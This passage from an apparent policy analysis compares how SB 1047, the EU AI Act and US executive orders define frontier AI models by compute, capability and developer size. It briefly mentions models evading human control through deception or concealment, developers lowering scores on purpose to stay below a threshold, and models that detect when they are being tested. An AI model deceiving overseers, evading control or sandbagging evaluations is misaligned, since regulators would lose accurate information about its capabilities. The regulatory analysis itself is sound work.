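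The word "all" made this demanding. Suppose a planned model has an 80% chance of scoring lower than the comparison model on each of ten benchmarks. If the results were independent, the chance that it would score lower on all ten would be 0.8^10, or about 11%. Real benchmark results tend to be correlated, so the true chance would be higher, but a slightly weaker model could still easily match or beat the comparison model on at least one benchmark.

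The exemption would still have corrected a serious fault in the fixed 2024 standard. Once one advanced model had qualified for it, clearly weaker models could have qualified by comparison. Mowshowitz argued in *SB 1047 Is Weakened* that this solved the problem of models being covered unnecessarily. *Thoughts on SB 1047*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, also expected exemptions to be common. They would have been common only if leading developers could rule out hazardous capabilities, which Anthropic and OpenAI were finding difficult by early 2026.

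#### Why the Assembly removed it

Industry groups called the exemption a catch-22 because, they said, a developer had to decide that a model was safe before training it but couldn't know that without training and testing it. The Senate Judiciary Committee answered that the bill let a developer that couldn't rule out danger train the model anyway, once it had put the precautions in place. The committee expected most developers to take that route.

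The committee was right about the text, and the April amendments made this clearer by changing "shall determine" to "may determine". The California Legislature softened the test again on 5 June. Developers now had to give "reasonable assurance" that a model lacked hazardous capabilities, which under the bill did not mean full or practical certainty.

The exemption was removed two weeks later. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) called it confusing to ask for an assessment of a model that didn't yet exist, and repeated the catch-22 complaint with apparent sympathy. It also argued that a bill that treated models above a certain size as inherently risky shouldn't fully exempt some of them. This second reason was stronger, because the $100 million floor meant that every developer the bill covered could afford a risk assessment.

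#### When the forecast was wrong

While the bill contained both provisions, a developer that expected a strong model and got a weak one could test the finished model and claim the exemption. But no provision extended the bill to a model that turned out stronger than its developer had reasonably expected.

The bill also protected a developer that wrongly claimed an exemption in good faith, as long as the developer reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it complied. The bill gave no such protection to a developer that honestly but unreasonably concluded that its model wasn't covered.

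### Could an agency publish the number?

An agency could remove most of the uncertainty by announcing each year how much training compute could reasonably be expected to produce 2024-level performance. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* considers what would happen if Congress copied the May 2024 clause into a federal statute without expressly giving any agency that job.

Before 2024, the agency would have had a good chance of defending its figure. Under the *Chevron* doctrine, if a statute did not address a question or was ambiguous, courts had to accept any reasonable interpretation by the agency, even if the judges would have chosen another, as the Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* explains. Courts assumed that Congress had left the gap for the agency to fill.

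This helped the Department of Energy win a dispute over electric motors. Congress had told the department to set efficiency standards for "small electric motors", which the department defined in 2010 as motors of between 0.25 and 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that anything above 1 horsepower wasn't small. The court found the statute ambiguous and the department's definition reasonable.

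In *Loper Bright* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may still find an agency's view persuasive. If the motor case came up today, a court that found the agency had no delegated power to define the term would choose the definition that better fitted the statute.

Suppose an agency uses the copied clause to set a threshold of 4 × 10^24 operations for 2027. A company trains a model with 5 × 10^24, using ordinary methods, and argues that nobody could have expected it to match the 2024 standard. The court would decide for itself whether "could" means a probable match or a possible one, and whether to assume the company's methods or the industry's best. It would give more weight to the agency's factual estimates, such as the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency. *Chevron's Legacy* (2025) notes that courts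 still give weight to agency interpretations that rest on facts.

The company could also argue, more simply, that a single national figure would cover some models the statute doesn't, because the statute covers a model only if its compute supports a certain expectation. Without delegated power, the agency could use its figure as evidence of what developers should expect, but probably couldn't enforce it as a rule.

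#### What an express power would change

*Loper Bright* left Congress free to give the job to an agency. The Court wrote that where a statute validly delegates authority, "courts must respect the delegation" (quoted in Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program, 2024). In September 2025, a federal appeals court upheld a penalty of nearly $47 million against Verizon after finding that Congress had given the Federal Communications Commission some discretion (Americans for Prosperity Foundation, 2025). A statute requiring an agency to publish a compute figure every year would have a firm legal basis.

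The wording of the agency's power would still matter. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* warns that authority to update a compute threshold might not let the agency switch to another measure after a technical breakthrough. A very broad power could be challenged under the "major questions" doctrine, under which courts want clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides a matter of great economic or political significance. An agency that had regulated by compute for ten years and then switched to capability might lack that authorisation.

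The Constitution also requires Congress to give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, but this test is easy to satisfy. The Supreme Court has struck down statutes on this ground only twice, both times in 1935, and it kept the test in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). An instruction to estimate the compute needed for 2024-level performance would surely pass.

Delay may be the bigger practical problem. Federal agencies normally have to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and respond to them, which takes from several months to several years. If the compute needed for a given capability falls to between a third and a sixth of its previous level each year, a threshold that takes a year to adopt will be three to six times too high when it takes effect. Congress could set a deadline or shorten the comment period for the annual update.

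### California follows its own rules

*Loper Bright* interprets a federal statute about federal agencies, so it would not have governed SB 1047. California's courts had never adopted *Chevron* as their general rule. Since the 1998 *Yamaha* case, they have decided for themselves what statutes mean, giving an agency's view whatever weight it deserves in context.

In *Center for Biological Diversity, Inc. v. Public Utilities Com* (2025), the California Supreme Court unanimously ended the unusual deference that judges had given the Public Utilities Commission. Environmental groups had challenged a cut in the price that utilities pay for electricity their customers generate, such as from rooftop solar panels. Justice Kruger described an agency's interpretation as "one among several tools available to the court" (quoted in Gibson Dunn's *California Supreme Court Rejects “Uniquely Deferential” Standard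 For Review Of Decisions*, 2025).

California's courts defer much more to regulations that an agency makes under a power the legislature has given it than to its guidance. SB 1047's April text didn't clearly give the new Frontier Model Division that power. It told the division to issue "guidance" by July 2026 on the thresholds and benchmarks for identifying covered models, and to review it at least every 24 months. A court could have disagreed with the guidance, and California generally bars agencies from enforcing guidelines of general application that haven't gone through its formal rulemaking process.

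The timetable was also poor. The bill would normally have taken effect in January 2025, leaving developers without guidance for up to 18 months. Over the 24 months between reviews, the compute needed to match the 2024 standard would have fallen by a factor of 9 if efficiency tripled each year, or by a factor of 36 if it grew sixfold each year.

The Assembly committee's June amendments were better drafted in this respect, although the expectation clause was no longer in the bill by then. They required the division to set the compute threshold by regulation from 2027 and update it every year, and they listed the factors it had to consider. If the division missed the first deadline, the original threshold would stay in force until it acted.

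### How to repair the clause

Expressly authorizing an agency to publish an annual compute figure would help most. The figure should bind both the agency and developers for the year, so that a company below it stays outside the definition even if its model turns out to be highly capable. If the agency is late, the previous year's figure should continue to apply. The agency could also list existing models that meet the standard, but a company couldn't use the list to determine whether a model it hasn't trained yet will meet it.

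Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, the Environmental Protection Agency keeps an inventory of chemicals already made in the United States. Any chemical not on it is "new", and the agency must review it before anyone manufactures it. Some entries are confidential to protect trade secrets, so a company that genuinely intends to make a chemical can ask the agency whether that chemical is one of them.

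An AI agency could give rulings on request in the same way. A developer would submit its planned model size, data, compute budget and results from smaller runs, and the agency would answer within, say, 30 days. The ruling would protect the developer as long as the information was accurate and the plan didn't change much. Rulings would be most useful to companies near the threshold, and would let the agency use one developer's private results without revealing them to another. The agency would need staff who could check a forecast, and security good enough to protect some of the industry's most valuable secrets.

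A safe harbour would protect developers from penalties for honest forecasting mistakes if they followed set steps. SB 1047's 30-day rule for the exemption is a good starting point. The developer would have to write down its forecast before training, use a recognised method and update the forecast when pretraining ended. Without those conditions, a developer could forecast the lowest capability it could defend and use the safe harbour to avoid the law.

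Finally, a law could impose duties once a finished model's measured score passes the capability threshold, regardless of what anyone expected. That would cover the surprisingly strong model that the clause seemed to miss. The law would need to require testing before developers used the model internally, or some would put off the test. The forecast would then matter only for precautions needed during training, such as protecting the weights, because those must be in place before the finished model is tested.

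## Capability definitions in EU law and US executive orders

SB 1047's expectation clause never became law, but the EU and two American presidents have defined advanced models by capability. The EU's AI Act compares a model with the most advanced ones of its time. President Biden's 2023 order described dangerous abilities, and President Trump's order of June 2026 relies on classified tests of hacking ability.

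### The EU test

The AI Act's strictest duties for model developers apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Providers of these models (roughly, the companies that develop them and put them on the European market) must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

To fall under these duties, a model must first be general-purpose, meaning that it can do a wide range of tasks competently. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission counts a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language or turn text into images or video. The rule is only an indication, so the transcription model mentioned earlier is too narrow to count even though it meets the rule, and an exceptionally versatile model counts even if it falls short.

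According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, the model must also have "high-impact capabilities", or the Commission must decide that it has equivalent capabilities or impact. Under Article 3(64) of the Act, a model has high-impact capabilities if it is at least as capable as the "most advanced" general-purpose models.

The Act's standard moves with the most advanced models, and the Commission confirms that it isn't fixed. Read literally, it is also very high, because few models match the best at any one time. The Act doesn't specify how many models count as "most advanced", which abilities to compare or how close a match has to be. SB 1047's phrase "similar or greater performance" left much the same questions open.

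Whether capability is enough is also debatable. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) argues that high-impact capabilities are necessary but not sufficient, because the Act defines systemic risk separately. That definition requires a significant impact on the EU market, through either the model's reach or harm to interests such as public health and safety. The Commission treats a model as covered once it has high-impact capabilities, but lets the provider argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. In practice, the two readings differ mainly over who has to prove whether the model poses systemic risk.

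### What the 10^25 figure does

The Act avoids most of these questions by presuming that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. This shifts the burden of proof to the provider, and the presumption stands unless there is good evidence against it. A model below the threshold can still qualify. In California, by contrast, a foundation model that exceeds the compute threshold is a frontier model by definition.

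Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider has two weeks to notify the Commission after it meets the condition or learns that it will. The notification gives the compute estimate to two significant figures and explains the method. A provider may have to notify the Commission before training ends if it can "reasonably foresee" that total compute is "reasonably likely" to pass the threshold.

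The EU therefore relies on reasonable foresight, as SB 1047 did, but the provider has to foresee its own use of computing power, which is much easier than foreseeing a model's performance. The Commission allows a 30% error, so a provider is in doubt only if its estimate is between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which differ by less than a factor of two. By the earlier estimate, the top and bottom of the doubtful range under SB 1047's clause differed by a factor of about 20 in compute, or more than 200 if the training method was new.

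### Arguing that a model is not advanced

A company might train a model in 2026 with 2 × 10^25 operations that is about as capable as GPT-4 was in 2023. The presumption would apply even though the model would not be among the most advanced.

The company can make that argument in its notification. The Commission expects the company to include benchmark results, or forecasts of them if the model isn't finished, and strongly advises adding details such as the model's size, data and training techniques. The Commission also considers how far the compute exceeds the threshold, so this company has an easier case than one that used 2 × 10^26 operations.

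The evidence must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. A company that relies on a forecast faces the same technical difficulties as a developer applying SB 1047's clause, but here the duties still apply if the forecast is uncertain. They also apply while the Commission considers the argument, and Article 52 sets no deadline for a decision. The duties end when the Commission informs the company that it has accepted the argument. Before refusing, the Commission must send the company a draft decision and hear its reply.

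This procedure works for a model that is already behind when its provider notifies the Commission, but less well for one that falls behind later. Article 52 allows a provider to submit arguments "with its notification", and allows later reassessment only for models that the Commission has designated individually. If a provider notifies the Commission of a leading model in 2025 and the model is mediocre by 2028, the provider has no express way to have its classification removed.

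### What providers must count

The Commission's guidelines settle several questions about counting compute that SB 53 leaves open. In general, providers should count all computation that contributed to the model's capabilities, including computation used to generate synthetic data that isn't publicly accessible, even data the provider discards. If a model generates 100 samples and the provider trains on the best 10, all 100 count. The same logic suggests providers should count discarded attempts in reinforcement learning, which accounted for most of the compute in the earlier example.

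Providers can leave out training a teacher model, training separate models that score answers, safety tests, and experiments that contributed only what staff learned from them.

For the distilled student from the earlier example, the total is 1.3 × 10^25 if the teacher's text is private, and the presumption applies. If the text is publicly accessible, the provider can leave out the compute used to generate it, and the total falls to 3 × 10^24. Two identical students could therefore have different legal statuses. The Commission allows the exclusion because public text written by a model may be impossible to tell apart from other public text. But the rule gives a provider close to the threshold a reason to publish its synthetic data.

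### Designation by the Commission

The Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk whatever its training compute. It can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a panel of independent scientific experts. Annex XIII of the Act gives seven criteria:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- training compute, or substitutes for it such as estimated cost or energy use
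- the types of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
- results on benchmarks and other evaluations of capability
- reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model
- the number of registered end users

Compute is only one item on the list, and the last two don't concern the model's capabilities. Because Article 51 refers to equivalent capabilities "or an impact", the Commission could probably designate a very popular model that is some way behind the best. The annex doesn't explain how to weigh the criteria, so a provider can't work out for itself whether its model would be designated.

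Designation also allows for capabilities discovered after a model's release. According to the explanatory note in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111*, people may understand a model's full capabilities better once it is on the market. The provider's duties start when the Commission informs it of the designation. After six months it can ask for a reassessment, but only with new reasons. The rules are harsher for a provider that crosses the compute threshold and fails to notify the Commission, since its duties date from the crossing and the Commission may fine it.

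#### A protein model below the threshold

*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission should use this power on ESM3, a model that designs proteins, because it is state of the art in its field and could help with certain stages of creating a biological threat. ESM3 took about 10^24 FLOP to train, a tenth of the threshold.

Even if that is right about the danger, the EU definition fits ESM3 badly. The model mainly outputs proteins rather than ordinary language, images or video, so it doesn't meet the Commission's rule of thumb and would have to qualify as general-purpose by exception. It would then need capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the most advanced general-purpose models, which write software and pass law exams. The Annex XIII criterion on types of output helps the case for including ESM3, because it mentions biological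 sequences. Biden's order dealt with such models more simply, by setting a separate 10^23 threshold for biological models, which ESM3 exceeded tenfold.

### A benchmark score for "most advanced"

The Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre, asked outside experts how to measure high-impact capabilities directly. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, combined scores on four benchmarks into one number. They took the results of more than 30 models and used principal component analysis, a statistical method that here finds the weighted combination of scores that best separates the models. Each benchmark received a weight:

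| Benchmark | Subject | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Many academic subjects | 2.60 |
| GPQA-diamond | Hard science questions | 3.27 |
| MATH-level-5 | Difficult mathematics | 2.30 |
| HumanEval | Programming | 1.98 |

A model's score is the weighted sum of its results on the four benchmarks, each expressed as a fraction between 0 and 1, minus 5.25. The regulator chooses a reference model whose score becomes the threshold. Hobbhahn and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o as an example, which gave a threshold of 0.99.

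Take a model that scores 70%, 45%, 55% and 88% on the four tests:

2.60 × 0.70 + 3.27 × 0.45 + 2.30 × 0.55 + 1.98 × 0.88 − 5.25 = 1.05

The model is just above the threshold. If it scored 43% on GPQA-diamond instead of 45%, its total would be 0.98, below the threshold. GPQA-diamond has 198 questions, so the difference is about four answers.

To keep costs down, Hobbhahn and colleagues would begin with the cheapest tests. In their illustration, a model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro needs no further testing. Models that pass take the science and mathematics tests, and only those still remaining take the more expensive tests, including software engineering. As a guide, they suggest that a benchmark is too expensive if a run costs more than $1,000 or takes a skilled person over three days.

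This is far more definite than the wording of Article 3(64), and a developer with a finished model could run the four basic tests in a few days. But the example is already out of date. Hobbhahn and colleagues warned in 2025 that HumanEval might be saturated and that MMLU-Pro was close to it. OpenAI's o1 was well ahead of GPT-4o by the end of 2024, so GPT-4o would now be far too low a standard for "most advanced". Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend updating the tests, threshold and instructions every six months. A developer whose training run takes longer than that might have to start it without knowing which tests or threshold will apply.

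The proposal is advice from outside experts, not Commission policy. The official text of Article 51, as consolidated on 27 July 2026, does not specify a benchmark.

### Compute as the working cutoff

*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* predicted that the 10^25 figure would matter more than the word "presumption" suggests, because it provides an actual cutoff. The Commission's guidelines support this prediction. Until the Commission adopts other criteria, a provider must notify it only if the provider crosses the compute threshold or makes a large enough modification to a model that already has high-impact capabilities. If a company matched the best models using 5 × 10^24 operations, its model would meet the definition in Article 3(64), but on the Commission's reading the company wouldn't have to report it.

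Training compute is legally only evidence of capability, and other evidence can outweigh it. In practice, most models are classified by their compute, so the accuracy of the compute figure matters.

In a second study for the Joint Research Centre, *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues (2025) recommended using compute to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models and reviewing the threshold regularly. They warned that the link between pretraining compute and capability had weakened, and said their recommendations would probably have been different a year earlier.

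Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test for EU's AI Act* that, as of April 2026, tens of models were likely to pass 10^25 within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the figure, but it hadn't committed to this, and the July text of Article 51 still had 10^25. The Commission can change the number through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, whereas California needs a new statute to change its own.

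A higher threshold would apply the presumption to fewer models, but it could exclude some of the best ones, as Kaplan's disclosure about the 2026 Claude models suggests. It seems better to keep the threshold low and let providers of plainly weaker models rebut the presumption more quickly.

The Commission gained its main enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, including the power to fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover and to have a model withdrawn. Its account of the preceding year, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, describes technical discussions with companies about managing risk and doesn't mention any rebuttals or designations. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the Commission made its first formal requests for information on 29 August. One set concerned security, outside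 evaluation and monitoring. Another went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published detailed summaries of their training data. Both sets were about how companies carried out their duties rather than which models were advanced enough to have them.

Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date. A complete list, together with any successful rebuttals, would show companies how the Commission applies the definition in practice.

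### Biden's two definitions

Biden's Executive Order 14110 defined a "dual-use foundation model" in two ways, which *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* compares. The main definition was a description. It covered models with at least tens of billions of parameters, trained on broad data and useful in many contexts, that performed very well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gave three examples:

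- making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically
- evading human control through deception or concealment

The description also covered a model that "could be easily modified" to have such abilities, even if its developer had added safeguards. This made sense because people who have a model's weights can often remove its safeguards.

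These words address the feared harms much more directly than a comparison with the best models does. But the order set no test for "substantially", "easily" or "high levels of performance", so two careful developers could have reached different conclusions about the same model. The minimum size was also a mistake, because it excluded any model with 9 billion parameters, however good it was at hacking.

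Companies only ever had to check the temporary compute thresholds, not this description, to work out whether to report a training run, because the Commerce Department never finished the technical conditions meant to replace those thresholds.

For general models, the duty therefore applied if and only if training compute exceeded 10^26 operations. A company couldn't escape it by showing that its model was harmless, and the government couldn't extend it to a dangerous model below the threshold without setting new conditions. Compute replaced the judgement about capability, whereas in the EU the Commission can still include a model below its compute threshold or exempt one above it.

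### A classified test of hacking ability

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. The order contains no compute threshold. It instructs officials to create a "classified benchmarking process" for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". They had 60 days, until 1 August according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

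The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive networks, makes the decision. The Director consults the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser, the head of the agency that defends civilian networks, and defence officials where appropriate.

Hacking is the only ability that matters for designation as a covered frontier model under Trump's order. A model that could guide an amateur through making a pathogen, but was poor at hacking, would have fitted Biden's description but wouldn't be covered by Trump's order. How a model ranks overall doesn't directly matter either, so a middling chatbot that was unusually good at breaking into networks could qualify.

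The order also calls for a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask the government whether a model under development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. The partners are supposed to use early access to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The order also directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. Designation is therefore partly a way to give defenders the strongest models first.

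The order provides no appeal, and its closing provisions include the standard statement that it creates no rights anyone can enforce against the government. Officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company might not learn its own model's score. A company that disagrees can decline to take part, since the order expressly states that it doesn't authorise mandatory licensing.

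#### The restrictions of summer 2026

Government pressure on developers that summer went beyond the voluntary framework. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). Anthropic restored them on 1 July. At the government's request, OpenAI also released GPT-5.6 only to a restricted group for about the first two weeks.

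*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI Framework* (De Mooy, 2026) places these episodes in an informal period with no published criteria, fixed timetable or clear legal basis. The withdrawal came seven weeks before officials were due to define a "covered frontier model", so Anthropic couldn't have used that definition to predict it. Hospitals, banks and universities that had built services on the models also learned that the government could cut off a supplier without warning.

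Lawfare calls the result a licensing system in practice. That fairly describes the pressure on companies, though the legal power came from export controls and not from the order. A developer that knew its model wasn't "covered" still couldn't be sure of releasing it on time.

### Secret tests and secret thresholds

There are good reasons to keep the tests secret. If the questions were published, they could end up in training data and inflate scores. Realistic hacking tests may also contain software flaws that nobody has fixed, or reveal which systems the government most wants to protect. Keeping the threshold secret also makes it harder for developers to cheat by lowering a model's score on purpose, because a developer that can't aim just below the threshold has to give up much more performance to be confident of staying under it.

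De Mooy accepts that reviewing powerful models before release is reasonable and that some technical detail should stay classified. She objects to the White House's plan to keep the whole framework secret, including the criteria for which models it covers. IAPS, an AI policy think tank, also noted that the order did not specify how models would qualify. De Mooy reports that about 100 organisations had been approved for early access, with no published rules for choosing them. She adds that the administration had reportedly told the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to stop publishing its assessments of models.

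She compares the framework with export controls on encryption and computers. For decades, the government kept its assessment methods classified but published thresholds, such as encryption key length or computer speed, so companies could check their own products against them.

The comparison is only partly convincing. A company can read the length of a key from the design, but hacking ability has no such unit, and a threshold score on a secret test would mean nothing to outsiders. The government could still publish which kinds of ability count, with worked examples, and explain how long a review can last and how to contest the result, without revealing any test questions. The argument for secrecy justifies withholding the test and perhaps the threshold score, but not the kinds of ability being tested or the rules for the review.

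### Could a developer know in advance?

Suppose two companies are planning general-purpose language models. Model A will take 5 × 10^24 operations to train, and its developer expects it to be among the world's best at finding and exploiting software flaws. Model B will take 2 × 10^26 operations and should be very good overall, but its developer plans to remove most material on hacking and weapons from the training data.

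| Rule | Model A | Model B | Can the developer tell before training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU presumption | Does not apply | Applies | Yes, from its compute plan |
| EU designation | Possible | Unnecessary | No, the Commission decides case by case |
| Biden's description | Probably covered | Probably not covered | Only by forecasting dangerous abilities |
| Biden's compute threshold | Not covered | Covered | Yes, from its compute plan |
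| Trump's classified test | Probably covered | Probably not covered | No, the threshold is secret |

Model A is probably the more dangerous of the two, but it falls outside the rules that establish early on whether a model is covered. The rules that would cover it depend on a forecast or on an official's later decision. Model B's developer can prepare for its European duties from the start, but its precautions with the training data won't remove those duties, because the EU compares general capability.

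Trump's order has an advantage over SB 1047's clause because the developer of Model A can ask the NSA for an authoritative answer, which would be more useful than any number of expert opinions about what "could reasonably be expected". But the order sets officials no deadline for replying, and they need a working model to test. By the time one exists, the developer has already paid for most of the training, and the period when it most needs to protect the weights has begun.

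## Combining the tests, and how the definitions compare

A compute count is available early but misses some capable models, and a performance test is more accurate but comes late. Legislators have therefore often combined tests. A law can cover every model that meets either of two tests, or only those that meet both, and this choice can change which models are covered more than moving either threshold would.

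### Either test, or both

Suppose developers release 100 models in a year, 20 of them dangerous and 80 harmless. A compute threshold covers 14 of the dangerous models and 16 of the harmless ones. A capability test covers 16 and 8. If the two tests make their mistakes independently, the combinations give these results:

| Rule | Dangerous models covered (of 20) | Harmless models covered (of 80) |
|---|---|---|
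| Compute alone | 14 | 16 |
| Capability alone | 16 | 8 |
| Either test | about 19 | about 22 |
| Both tests | about 11 | about 2 |

An "either" rule misses a dangerous model only if both tests miss it, which happens 6% of the time here (0.3 × 0.2). A "both" rule misses a dangerous model if at least one test misses it, which happens 44% of the time (1 − 0.7 × 0.8). In practice the gap between the rules would be smaller, because large training runs tend to produce capable models, so the two tests often agree.

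The May 2024 version of SB 1047 covered any model that met either its compute test or its "could reasonably be expected" test. By 2026 the compute test would have added almost no models, since anyone who used more than 10^26 operations could expect to match a model trained with that much compute in 2024. The compute test was still useful because the biggest developers could tell that their models were covered without forecasting performance.

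The final text required a model to meet both a compute test and a cost test, but the two measured nearly the same thing, since cost is compute multiplied by a price. The cost test therefore did little to distinguish dangerous models from harmless ones, and falling prices would have raised the amount of compute needed to meet both tests. If 10^26 operations cost $56 million, a developer would have had to use about 1.8 × 10^26 before the bill applied.

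*Frontier AI Auditing* suggests an "either" rule with several parts, one for general capability and others for specific dangers. A protein-design model could then qualify on biological risk despite a very low general score. Knowledgeable regulators could limit the extra burden on harmless models by granting quick exemptions. The paper notes that people differ in how much they mind each kind of error, and that some start-ups might not launch a product if they had to pay for an audit first.

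### Compute first, then testing

A two-stage rule uses compute to pick out models for closer testing. For any duties that depend on the test results, it is a "both" rule, so it needs a low compute threshold and a cheap first round of tests.

Suppose 306 models exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, the top of Kumar and Manning's forecast. Running four benchmarks on each model, at Hobbhahn and colleagues' limit of $1,000 per benchmark run, would cost about $1.2 million. That cost would be spread over several years and many companies. Only the models with strong results would go on to expensive tests for hacking or weapons knowledge.

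The duty to protect the weights can't wait for test results, so it would have to start at the compute threshold. A two-stage rule would still miss small specialised models and distilled models unless the law included them separately.

### Judging the company

A law can also use a threshold based on the developer's size. Revenue and spending appear in a company's accounts, and whether a developer meets the threshold doesn't change each time it trains a model. SB 53 sets the threshold at $500 million in gross revenue for the preceding calendar year, including affiliates' revenue, so a company knows early each January whether it is above that amount.

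Michigan's House Bill 4668 relies on spending alone. It would cover a company that had spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on any one model, according to the Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*. A California ballot initiative proposed a new commission to regulate companies that do substantial AI research in the state and exceed certain size thresholds, according to the *Fiscal Impact Estimate Report* (2026) from the California Legislative Analyst’s Office.

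Anthropic (2026) combined the two approaches in a framework published in June and addressed mainly to the federal government. A developer would have duties if it both

- develops models that take more than 10^25 FLOP to train, and
- earns more than $500 million a year from AI, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

The compute threshold is a tenth of California's. The company argues that the duties should apply to models capable enough to pose catastrophic risks, and that models trained with roughly this much compute might now be that capable. It concedes that dangerous models may come to need less compute, and that a capability threshold may then make sense. Until then, an agency would review the criteria at least once a year.

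The revenue and spending tests improve on SB 53's in two ways. Counting only revenue from AI would leave out a company like Airbnb, which earns billions from other business. The spending alternative would include a laboratory that spends $2 billion on research and sells nothing, whereas California exempts such a laboratory from the full safety framework.

But the proposal would leave out any small company, however capable its model. In July 2025, Anthropic had suggested a revenue threshold of $100 million, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models*, so the 2026 version exempts more companies on revenue. Exempting small companies is reasonable if only rich companies can build dangerous models, but rapid gains in efficiency make that less likely every year.

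Past revenue can also be a poor guide to what a company is doing now. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill from Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require companies above certain dollar thresholds to be able to shut down a model or cut off access to it. Mowshowitz, in *AI #179 Part 2*, supports the bill but points out that it uses a model's past revenue, so every new model starts outside the law. He considers the day of release the most dangerous. He expects the sponsors to switch to either the whole company's revenue or the revenue it anticipates. Of the two, only anticipated revenue would require another forecast.

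A company test by itself also can't define a frontier model. If it did, a large company would have the same duties for its spam filter as for its best chatbot.

### Judging how well people understand the model

Outside researchers may have studied one model for a year while nobody outside the developer has seen another, equally capable model. A knowledge-based definition would cover the unfamiliar model until its developer or an independent tester had shown what it could do and how it behaved.

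SB 1047's limited duty exemption was partly such a test, and so was Jakub Pachocki's proposal for limits on pretraining loss that developers would not cross until they reached a milestone in understanding their models. Anthropic's framework has a milder version, which would require a new system card (the document that reports a model's test results) when a model is materially more capable in a risk area than the developer's previous models, or has materially weaker safeguards than a comparable earlier model.

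Unlike a compute count or a score, this approach directs attention to surprises. It could also lift the duties on an old model once people have learned what it does, which is a better reason than twelve months having passed.

The difficulty is deciding when a model is understood. One possible test is to have a developer forecast its model's results on a set of secret tasks, which an independent tester would then run. If 18 of 20 forecasts were close, the developer would have shown some understanding. It might still know little about how the model behaves outside tests, particularly if the model can detect when it is being tested. A rule based on changes from the previous model has a different weakness, because a developer that releases a slightly better model every month may never make a "material" change.

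### Leaving the definition to an agency

*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes a common arrangement in which Congress enacts a general definition and an agency issues a more technical one that it can update. This combines the legitimacy of a statute with the agency's expertise.

California has twice considered this. A later version of SB 1047 would have given the yearly update to the state's Government Operations Agency, which would have housed a new Board of Frontier Models, according to LegiPlex's *California 2023-2024 Regular Session*. SB 53 at one stage let the Attorney General adjust which developers it covered, but legislators replaced that power with an annual advisory report from the Department of Technology, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

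The Center for Data Innovation wants the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to write the capability definition it proposes. It argues that developers can get around a compute threshold not only by distillation but also by pruning parts of a large model or storing its parameters with less precision, which can keep much of the model's ability at a small fraction of the cost of training another one. It also wants to keep American definitions from diverging.

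The proposal identifies the right target but leaves the agency the hardest work, which is choosing the tests and deciding what score is dangerous. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes a similar criticism of OpenAI's plan for a federal framework, whose main requirements depend on evaluation methods, measures of loss of control and certified assessors that don't exist yet. The institute expects them to take years to develop.

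CAISI may not get this role. A June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act would have formally established it within the Commerce Department (*GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*, Office of Rep. Lori Trahan), but the bill that grew out of that draft gives the main role to someone else.

### The federal bills of 2026

That bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced on 23 July with four other members of the House. It sets tiers of duties based on developer size, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026).

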